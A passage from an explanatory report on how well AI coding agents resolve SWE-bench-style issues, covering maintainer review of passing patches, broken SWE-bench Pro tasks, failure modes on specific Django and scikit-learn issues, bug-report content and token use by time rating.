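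They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that 100% would mean doing as well as the human patches. The adjusted merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rates. Roughly half of the patches that passed would not have been merged.

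Some of the rejected patches had poor code quality, while others broke existing code or failed to fix the reported problem. The agents had no chance to respond to reviews as a human developer would, so METR doesn't regard the rejections as evidence of a fixed limit on what the models can do. But it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

METR then fitted time horizons using the annotators' time ratings, first with the hidden tests and then with the maintainers' decisions:

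| Model | Horizon by hidden tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The shorter horizons don't necessarily mean that maintainers were harsher on slow issues. In Vals AI's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolves 83% of the quickest issues and 31% of those estimated to take 1 to 4 hours. If maintainers rejected half of the passing patches in both groups, these rates would become about 42% and 16%. The horizon would fall sharply because the model would resolve fewer than half of even the quickest issues, and the gap between the two groups would shrink from 52 points to 26.

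The same rule would cut one of the strongest models' resolve rates on quick and slow issues from 97% and 95% to 49% and 48%. Slow issues would look harder again only if maintainers rejected patches for them at a higher rate than patches for quick issues. That is plausible, because a larger patch gives a reviewer more to object to, but METR reported time horizons, not merge rates by time bucket. METR could check this with its existing data, because the maintainers estimated how long each patch would have taken them to write.

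A team that delegates issues to a model therefore still has work to do after a patch passes the tests. Even if a strong model passes equally often on quick and slow issues, its patches for the slow ones may need more correction. The study can't show whether this is true of the models of late 2026.

### Does the difference return on newer issues?

Failures do return when models attempt harder issues. The best-known harder set is SWE-bench Pro, whose reference patches change about ten times as many lines as those in SWE-bench Verified. R&D World (2026) lists these scores from June 2026, all for Anthropic models:

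| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Mythos 5 fails about 20% of SWE-bench Pro, more than four times its failure rate on SWE-bench Verified. This gap would appear if Verified had become too easy for models, or if they remembered fewer of the fixes in Pro. When OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, its probes had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation there than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete reference patch.

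The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with human checks identified 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers identified 249. A model that fails 20% of the public tasks fails about 146, fewer than either count, so all its failures could be on broken tasks. A lower score on SWE-bench Pro therefore isn't clear evidence that the model fails at longer work.

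Some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem engineers chose most often was tests that check too little, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 tasks, found the same problem. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supply one. In another, the tests require the wrong answer because the original developers made a mistake that they corrected only later. Flaws like these could hide a real effect of task length as easily as they could create a false one.

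Models still fail many tasks on some other coding benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on Cursor Bench (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*) and 29.3% on FrontierCode (The Decoder, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A model can therefore score nearly perfectly on SWE-bench Verified and still fail most tasks on another benchmark. These scores don't show whether task length is the reason, since the benchmarks also differ in subject and grading.

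Freshly collected issues are better for separating memory from difficulty. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini resolved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the new SWE-rebench issues with the same scaffold, a difference of 29.5 points. Disguising the repositories lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by 11.2 points. If familiarity explains roughly that much of the difference, the other 18 points probably come mainly from harder issues, although the disguise may not have removed all the benefit of memory.

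Scores depend heavily on the settings a model runs with. Vals AI reports that GPT-5.4-mini scores 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while Chen and colleagues report 46.8% with the same scaffold but different settings. A fair comparison between old and new issues has to keep those settings fixed, as Chen and colleagues did.

None of these scores for newer sets is broken down by human time. The sets that do have a breakdown, such as Multi-SWE-bench and MobileDev-Bench, show much higher failure rates on slow issues, but their results are for older and weaker models. The missing experiment would test the strongest current models on new issues with fair tests and measured human times from a few minutes to several days. If failure rates rose steadily with human time, the narrow range of times in SWE-bench Verified would best explain why the difference nearly vanished. If the models failed quick and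 slow issues equally often, engineer time would no longer be useful for choosing what to delegate to them.

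## Which issues are quick for engineers but hard for models, and the reverse?

An estimate of engineer time covers reading unfamiliar code, deciding what the fix should do, typing it and running the tests. Agents do some of this work in negligible time. In Vals AI's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about three minutes per issue and Claude Opus 5 just under ten, although the annotators had estimated that 61% of the issues would take an engineer more than 15 minutes. An issue that is slow for an engineer only because there is a lot to read or type should therefore be easy for an agent. An issue can be quick for an engineer but hard for an agent if the right line of code depends on a choice that the issue doesn't specify but a maintainer would make immediately.

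### Small fixes that models got wrong

In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three times each on 100 issues drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified. They examined by hand the 243 attempts, out of 900, that failed. The paper doesn't give time ratings for individual issues, but two issues that the models consistently failed have reference patches small enough to fit OpenAI's description of the shortest time bucket. The patch for django-13023 replaces one line with one new line, and the patch for django-11790 replaces one line with three.

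In django-13023, Django's decimal field crashes with a `TypeError` when it receives a dictionary, instead of reporting an invalid value. The reference patch also catches `TypeError` and `ValueError`. The models caught only the `TypeError` that the issue mentions, but the hidden tests require both. Jiang and colleagues consider this unfair. That is debatable, because converting an empty list to a decimal number in Python raises a `ValueError`. An engineer who tried a few other wrong inputs would have found the second error within a minute.

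The test for django-11790 is harder to defend. To resolve the issue, a patch must include the maximum length of a username in the login form's HTML. The reference patch stores that length as a number, while the models' patches stored it as text. The browser receives identical HTML either way, but the test passes only if the stored value is a number. Django's own helper functions can convert the length to text, so an agent could fail the test by using the framework normally.

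Jiang and colleagues tested their explanation by adding warnings to the prompts. For django-13023, the warning said that issue descriptions may be incomplete and that hidden tests often cover more than the issue describes. All three models then caught both errors and passed. For django-11790, the warning said that helper functions may turn numbers into text, and Gemini went from never passing to passing every time. The models could write these fixes once the prompts pointed to what the tests required, so missing information is a well-supported cause of these failures.

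OpenAI's annotation instructions include a grade for tests that accept most correct solutions but may reject some unusual ones, and issues with that grade stayed in the benchmark. A solution that is unusual among engineers may be the usual one among models, in which case the models all fail. The time rating doesn't reflect this risk, because the annotators assumed that the issue was sound.

Some hidden requirements can be inferred from the existing code. Issue django-14771 asks Django's development server to pass on Python's `-X` options when it restarts itself. In one attempt, Gemini passed each option as two separate arguments, `-X` and `utf8`, while the reference patch joins them into `-Xutf8`. Python accepts both forms, but the test passes only with the joined one. Jiang and colleagues blame the test, which is partly fair, but the existing line just above the change joins a similar option,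 `-W`, in the same way, so a maintainer would probably have copied that form.

A misleading suggestion can also make a small fix hard. In scikit-learn-26194, a function that measures how well a classifier separates two groups returned a threshold above 1, which is confusing when the scores are probabilities. The person who reported this suggested capping the threshold at 1, and one of Gemini's patches tried this. The maintainers instead set that threshold to infinity, which guarantees that the curve starts at zero. Jiang and colleagues treat Gemini's patch as a failure of reasoning, but infinity was also a choice of convention, and someone with only the issue text could not have known that the maintainers would prefer it.

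GPT-5 failed scikit-learn-13135 after missing an editing error that an engineer would probably have noticed. The software divides data into ranges, and their boundaries came out in the wrong order. GPT-5 first tried to sort the values from which the boundaries are calculated, which was the right approach. But its editing command was malformed and never added the new line to the file, and no error was reported. When its tests kept failing, GPT-5 sorted the final boundaries instead.

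None of these cases has a measured human time, unlike METR's five-minute request for short comments in ten files, which models also failed.

### Slow issues that models resolved

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the time ratings of the 40 SWE-bench Verified issues it used, and more than half are in the 1-to-4-hour bucket. In Vals AI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 resolved all 42 issues in that bucket, including the ones used in the paper. The seven strongest runs had 16 failures in the bucket between them, so at most four of the 42 issues can have gone unresolved in most of those runs (four or more).

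One of the listed issues, django-13212, asks Django's built-in validators to include the rejected value in their error messages, such as "'blah' is not a valid email". The reference patch makes nearly the same small addition in many places. An engineer has to find and check each place, which may explain the long estimate, but an agent can make repetitive edits with little difficulty. Balepur and colleagues found that agents working on artificial programs edited 200 functions nearly as reliably as five. Tests that check many validators seem fair because the request covers the built-in validators in general.

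The patch for django-13344 is short, so the long estimate probably reflects the search for the cause. When Django runs asynchronously, the first middleware (a component that processes every request and response) receives an unfinished computation instead of a response. The reference patch makes several middleware classes call the parent class's setup code they had skipped. An engineer has to trace a request through several layers of code to find the skipped call, while an agent can read those layers in seconds. A patch that repaired only one class would rightly fail, because the fault affects whichever middleware comes first.

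In sphinx-11510, users of the documentation tool Sphinx can modify the text of a source file as it is read, but not text included from another file. The human developers fixed this by wrapping the single method that all included text passes through. In one failed attempt, GPT-5 instead copied more than 100 lines from Docutils, a library Sphinx depends on. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to this strategy and do not fault the tests. Engineers type slowly, so they have a reason to look for a short solution, while an agent can produce 100 lines almost as easily as five.

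These explanations of individual issues are only plausible. An agent might also have resolved any of the three because its model had memorized the public fix. Researchers could test for this by disguising the repositories, as Chen and colleagues did, and checking whether the agents still resolve the issues.

Vals AI doesn't name the three issues rated above 4 hours, but its results suggest that one of them is much easier for models than the other two. Of the 61 runs that resolved less than 79% of the benchmark, 35 resolved exactly one of the three issues and 26 resolved none. If the three issues had been equally hard and the results independent, about six of these runs should have resolved two or more, but none did. Most of the 35 successes were therefore probably on the same issue. If all of them were, 57% of these runs resolved that issue, although they resolved an average of only 32% of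 the issues rated at 1 to 4 hours.

### How common is each kind of mistake?

Jiang and colleagues gave each of the 243 failures a single label, for the earliest mistake that led to it.

| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the issue, or following a misleading hint | 71 | 29% |
| Missing some of the places that needed changes | 17 | 7% |
| Choosing a partial or wrong fix | 90 | 37% |
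| Failing to carry out an edit | 4 | 2% |
| Reasonable patch rejected by strict tests | 40 | 16% |
| Breaking other code, or running code at the wrong moment | 21 | 9% |

Unnoticed editing errors like the one in scikit-learn-13135 are therefore rare. Misleading hints account for 27 failures, nine for each model. Wrong decisions are far more common than failures to find the code, which fits the idea that agents save time on reading and searching but not on judgement.

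Jiang and colleagues conclude that models, like people, tend to write shallow, partial fixes, but also make mistakes of their own, such as continuing as if a failed edit had worked. Their evidence for the comparison with people is weak because they compared failed model patches with reference patches that maintainers had accepted, and had no failed human attempts. To learn whether engineers make the same mistakes, researchers would have to give them the same issues under the same conditions, including no chance to ask the maintainers questions.

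Finding the right code is a much bigger problem in Sun and Hansen (2026)'s *BC-Bench*, which has 101 bugs in Microsoft's business software. The programs are in AL, a specialised language with very little public code: GitHub had 338 AL repositories under a common open licence, compared with about 2.4 million Python repositories of all kinds. The reference patches are about as small as those in SWE-bench Verified, averaging 19 lines in 1.3 files. Claude Opus 4.6, running in GitHub Copilot, failed 176 of 505 attempts:

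- In 52 failures (30%), it edited none of the files that the reference patch changed.
- In 32 (18%), it edited the right file but the wrong part of it.
- In 78 (44%), it edited the right part but wrote the wrong fix.
- The other 14 ran out of time or produced code that didn't build.

In *BC-Bench*, 48% of the failures involved editing the wrong place, compared with 7% in the study of Python issues. Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Sun and Hansen compared locations automatically, so a failed patch counts as in the wrong place whenever it doesn't overlap the reference patch, even if the problem could have been fixed there. Jiang and colleagues looked for the first mistake in each attempt. The agents in *BC-Bench* also couldn't compile or run the code.

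Models' familiarity with the repositories probably explains some of the rest. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* gave agents an index of the available files, which they used 4.8 times per run on office documents but only 0.2 times on coding tasks. The paper reports that strong models can recall exact files from the repositories in these coding tasks, an advantage they would lack in a company's private code.

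Sun and Hansen also found that Claude often repeated the same wrong fix. They examined the 22 tasks on which it edited the right place but got the fix wrong. The fix was incomplete in ten of them, used the wrong business logic in another ten, and misused the language or its libraries in two. Of the 78 failed patches for these tasks, 24 were exact copies of another failed patch for the same task. On two tasks, all five attempts produced the same wrong patch, so trying again would probably not have helped.

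### What the bug report tells the agent

A bug report sometimes contains the solution, which helps an agent but should hardly affect the time rating, because the annotators had already seen the reference patch. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information matters. They marked up the 441 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, then ran three models three times on each.

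The researchers fitted a logistic regression that also included the time rating, the size of the reference patch and the length of the report. The results are odds ratios, the factors by which the odds of success change. The time rating has three levels because they combined the two longest buckets.

| Feature of the issue | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fix suggested in code | 3.97 | 1.21 to 13.01 |
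| Fix suggested in words | 3.16 | 1.41 to 7.07 |
| Time rating, one level longer | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
| Larger reference patch (one standard deviation, log scale) | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.52 |
| Longer report (one standard deviation, log scale) | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.94 |

For example, if an agent has an 80% chance of resolving an issue in the shortest time bucket (odds of 4 to 1), it would have a 67% chance (2 to 1) on an otherwise identical issue in the next bucket and a 50% chance (even odds) on one rated above an hour. A fix suggested in words would raise that 50% to about 76%.

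The statistical model is unusual in including both the time rating and patch size. The rating contained information that patch size did not, and this held for each of the three language models separately. Bruno and colleagues measured associations in the data used to fit the model, so the result doesn't show how much the rating would improve predictions on new issues.

Most of the difference between issues also remained unexplained. The regression gives each issue its own adjustment for being easier or harder than its features imply. Across the eight versions the researchers fitted, these adjustments had a standard deviation of between 2.4 and 5.5 log odds, whereas a difference of one level in the time rating corresponds to only about 0.7. Two issues with the same rating, patch size and kind of report can therefore differ far more in difficulty for models than a typical quick issue differs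 from a typical slow one.

Reports that suggest a fix may describe bugs that were easier to begin with, so Bruno and colleagues also did an experiment. They took 65 reports that contained every kind of information, removed one kind at a time, and ran the agents on each version. Removing the suggested fixes multiplied the odds of success by 0.65. Removing clues about the bug's location had no clear effect on its own, but removing them together with the suggested fixes multiplied the odds by 0.42. Engineers highly value the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug, but removing these made no clear difference while the other information remained.

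The experiment is the best evidence that a suggested fix itself helps. The effect is smaller than the regression implies, perhaps because clues about location partly made up for the missing fix. The benefit came mainly from suggestions that contained the whole solution. Of the 114 suggested fixes that the researchers checked against the reference patches, 68 were complete, 29 were partial, 13 described an alternative and only 4 were misleading. Following suggestions therefore usually works well for an agent, even though it leads to failures like the one on scikit-learn-26194.

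There is no comparable evidence that long reports cause failures. People may write more about complicated bugs, and the experiment did not vary length separately from content. A team that shortened its bug reports without removing anything useful might see no improvement.

### Does agent effort rise with the time rating?

Agents do more work on issues with longer time estimates, but the relationship is loose. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that agents' runs become longer as the human difficulty rating rises. It describes two issues that SWE-agent resolved with the model DeepSeek-V3. On an easy SymPy issue, the agent went straight to the faulty file and finished in 10 steps. On a medium scikit-learn issue, it had to search for the right place, added tests for unusual cases, and took 15 steps.

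*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* had eight models each attempt all 500 issues four times and found a correlation of 0.32 between time rating and tokens used. Some issues went against the trend in both directions. For example, about 11% of issues rated above an hour took fewer tokens than the average issue rated under 15 minutes. Token use also varied by chance between a model's four runs on the same issue, with the highest count typically about twice the lowest.

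Token counts measure a different kind of effort from an engineer's hours. Most tokens come from the agent rereading its own history, because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, GPT-6 Luna averaged 32 steps per coding task, writing about 11,000 tokens and rereading 860,000. If each step adds c tokens to the history, reading it at each of n steps takes c × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens. Ten steps take 55c and twenty take 210c, so doubling the steps almost quadruples the reading. A few long runs can therefore make up most of the average token count.

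Failure also makes runs longer. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 issues they all failed than on the 230 they all resolved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. In the most expensive runs, agents also did more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Agents fail more often on issues that take engineers longer, so failed runs probably account for some of the link between time rating and token use. Comparing only successful runs across the time buckets would show how much of the link remains.

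Many failed runs nevertheless use few tokens. Of the 3,068 failed runs across both parts of the study by Bruno and colleagues, only 27% reached the limit of 75 steps, while 68% ended with the agent submitting an incorrect patch. Gemini's incorrect patch for django-14771 passed the test that Gemini had written, so the test gave no sign that more work was needed. A token limit would catch agents that repeat themselves without making progress, but not those that quickly write a plausible patch and miss an unstated requirement.
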